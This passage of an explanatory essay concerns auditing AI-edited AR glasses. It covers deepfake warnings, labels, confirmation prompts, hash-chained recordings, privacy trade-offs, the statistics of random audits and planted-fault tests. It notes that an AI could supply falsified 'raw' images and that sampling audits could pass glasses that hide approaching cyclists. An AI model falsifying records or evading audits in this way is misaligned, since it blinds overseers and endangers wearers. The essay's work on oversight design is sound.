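The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. Across three experiments, most people still relied on the video after this warning, including people who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the video as part of the plot, because the whole story was fictional.

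Ignoring a label is sometimes reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of people who saw a label saying whether an AI or a human wrote a message believed the label, but the labels didn't significantly change how far the messages shifted their views on a policy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made text seem less accurate and its subject less interesting, but had no significant effect on support for the policy the text described.

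People can learn from a label where something came from, but they still have to decide what to do about it. Eighty-eight percent of the Vision Pro wearers walked around virtual obstacles, and most of them knew what they were avoiding.

### Confirming before acting

Wang and colleagues also propose that the operating system require confirmation before consequential actions, much as a phone requires permission before an app can use the camera. For example, a shopper might have to look at the unaltered product before paying, which would reveal that a brand logo was virtual. Because the operating system controls the confirmation, a compromised app can't skip it. Wang and colleagues report no trial of this proposal.

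Asking people to confirm suits actions that pass through the device, such as payments. Stepping off a kerb isn't such an action, and a pedestrian can't confirm that a cyclist is real if the glasses have hidden the cyclist. Frequent requests would probably also train people to agree without looking, just as frequent alarms led some ships' crews to silence them.

On the street, the glasses could instead switch to unedited video whenever the wearer approached a kerb, so the wearer wouldn't need to suspect anything or press a button. The glasses would have to detect the kerb or find it on a map, but kerbs stay in one place, so this should be easier than detecting every cyclist.

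### Records of what the glasses showed

After a collision, a recording may be the only good evidence of what the glasses displayed, because people often misremember whether an object was real or virtual. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) reviews five studies of this error. In the four that used virtual reality, people made it 17% to 27% of the time. In the one that used augmented reality, with simple shapes seen through a webcam, they made it more than 40% of the time, which is close to guessing. Handling the shapes reduced the rate to 27%.

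*On the Go with AR* (2025) found that people mistook physical objects for virtual ones more often than they mistook virtual objects for physical ones. A pedestrian who saw a real cyclist could therefore honestly tell the police that the cyclist was virtual.

A useful record needs both the raw camera images and the displayed ones, with matching times. To expose tampering, the device can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, and an outside organisation that holds a copy of the latest one can detect the change. But this only reveals changes made after the recording. If the AI supplied a false "raw" image, the record would preserve it, so the camera should sign its images before the AI receives them.

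Shoaib, Suh and Hassan (2025), in *Principled and Automated Approach for Investigating AR/VR Attacks*, built a system that reconstructs attacks on a Meta Quest 2 from event logs. They tested it on 25 known attacks, including ones that cover the screen or erase objects, and it added less than 6% to the headset's workload. In one example, an investigator starts with an alert that the wearer has crossed a safety boundary, traces it back through changes to the headset's boundaries, and finds a malicious program on a connected computer.

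The system assumes that attackers haven't altered the logs or taken full control of the headset, so Shoaib and colleagues suggest adding protection against tampering. The system also records events but not the displayed images, so an investigator could learn which program changed the view but might not learn that a cyclist had disappeared from it. If nobody gets hurt or raises an alert, the investigator has no obvious place to start.

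### The privacy cost of recording

Glasses that recorded everything would film every passer-by and the inside of the wearer's home. The wearer's own movements are sensitive too, because patterns of gaze and head movement may be enough to identify a person, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAESAR*.

Leaving things out of a recording protects people's privacy but makes the recording less useful as evidence. In the rocket-building experiment, the researchers saved the virtual content without the camera video, partly to protect participants' privacy, so their recordings couldn't show whether a virtual piece had covered something real. Roesner and Kohno describe a design in which real-world objects can signal glasses to stop recording in a bathroom or to remove bystanders from the video. Removing bystanders would destroy the evidence auditors would need to check whether the glasses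 had hidden people from the wearer.

One compromise is for the glasses to overwrite their recording every minute and keep it only after a fall or when the wearer asks. They could also save short clips at random for auditors. Three hundred two-second clips add up to only ten minutes of video. The clips would still show strangers who hadn't agreed to be recorded, so auditors should have to delete them soon after checking them.

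### What an audit of 300 samples can show

Auditors can compare the raw and displayed images side by side and take their time. The people who checked *ViDDAR*'s test images worked in much the same way. They viewed images on a computer monitor and rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that virtual content fully or partially obstructed the key object. Auditors could rate the same statements for real recordings. They would catch covered and missing objects and many changes of meaning, but not anything the camera had missed.

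If auditors pick 300 moments at random from many wearers' recordings and find no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1%, as with the 300 trials for missed cyclists. If they find one violation, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The samples must be independent. Three hundred frames from a single ten-second clip show nearly the same scene, so they are worth little more than one sample. The auditors must also recognise every violation, and their result applies only to the version of the software they sampled.

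Even a sound result offers limited reassurance. A rate just below 1% could mean almost 36 seconds of violations in every hour, and the cyclist reaches the pedestrian in only 3.6 seconds. Random moments also rarely include danger. If a cyclist is approaching in one moment out of 1,000, the chance that 300 random moments include no approaching cyclist is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Glasses that hid every approaching cyclist would therefore pass the audit about three times out of four.

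Auditors should also check 300 separate encounters with cyclists. If they found no violations, they could conclude that the glasses hide fewer than about 1% of cyclists in encounters like those. Using the glasses' own recogniser to find the encounters would leave out the cyclists it had missed, so auditors could instead use a second sensor or ask testers to cycle past wearers at recorded times.

### Planting events to see what wearers miss

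Testers can alter the view on purpose and count how many wearers report the change. This measures whether wearers notice problems, which recorded images don't show.

Zhu and colleagues built CAESAR, a search-and-rescue game for teams wearing headsets, to run such tests. It can delay the display, change the brightness of the surroundings, give players false information or show a hazard in the wrong place. It also records when each fault occurs and what the players do. In the first study, 22 people played through five floors with added delays of 0 to 62 milliseconds. Their trust in the system didn't fall, so a maker relying on trust ratings to reveal faults would have missed the delays. Trust was slightly higher with most of the delays than without any, but everyone met the delays in the same order, starting with none, so the rise could reflect growing familiarity with the game.

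Planted events can also help a maker interpret complaints. Suppose testers remove 100 harmless objects from view and wearers report 20 of them. If wearers also report four removals that nobody planted, the true number of unplanted removals is probably closer to 20. This estimate works only if the planted removals are about as easy to notice as the others. Wearers who expect a test will also look harder than usual, so testers should plant events rarely.

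Testers can't ethically hide a cyclist from someone crossing a real road. They could use a closed course, with the participants' consent, or hide something harmless, such as a shop sign. Neither test fully reproduces the surprise and distraction of a busy street.

Designers can run these tests before release and change whatever wearers keep missing. Outside auditors can repeat them, but they need access to recordings and the software customers use. Regulators can make that access a condition of sale, require a new audit after a major update, and order a company to switch off a feature that fails.
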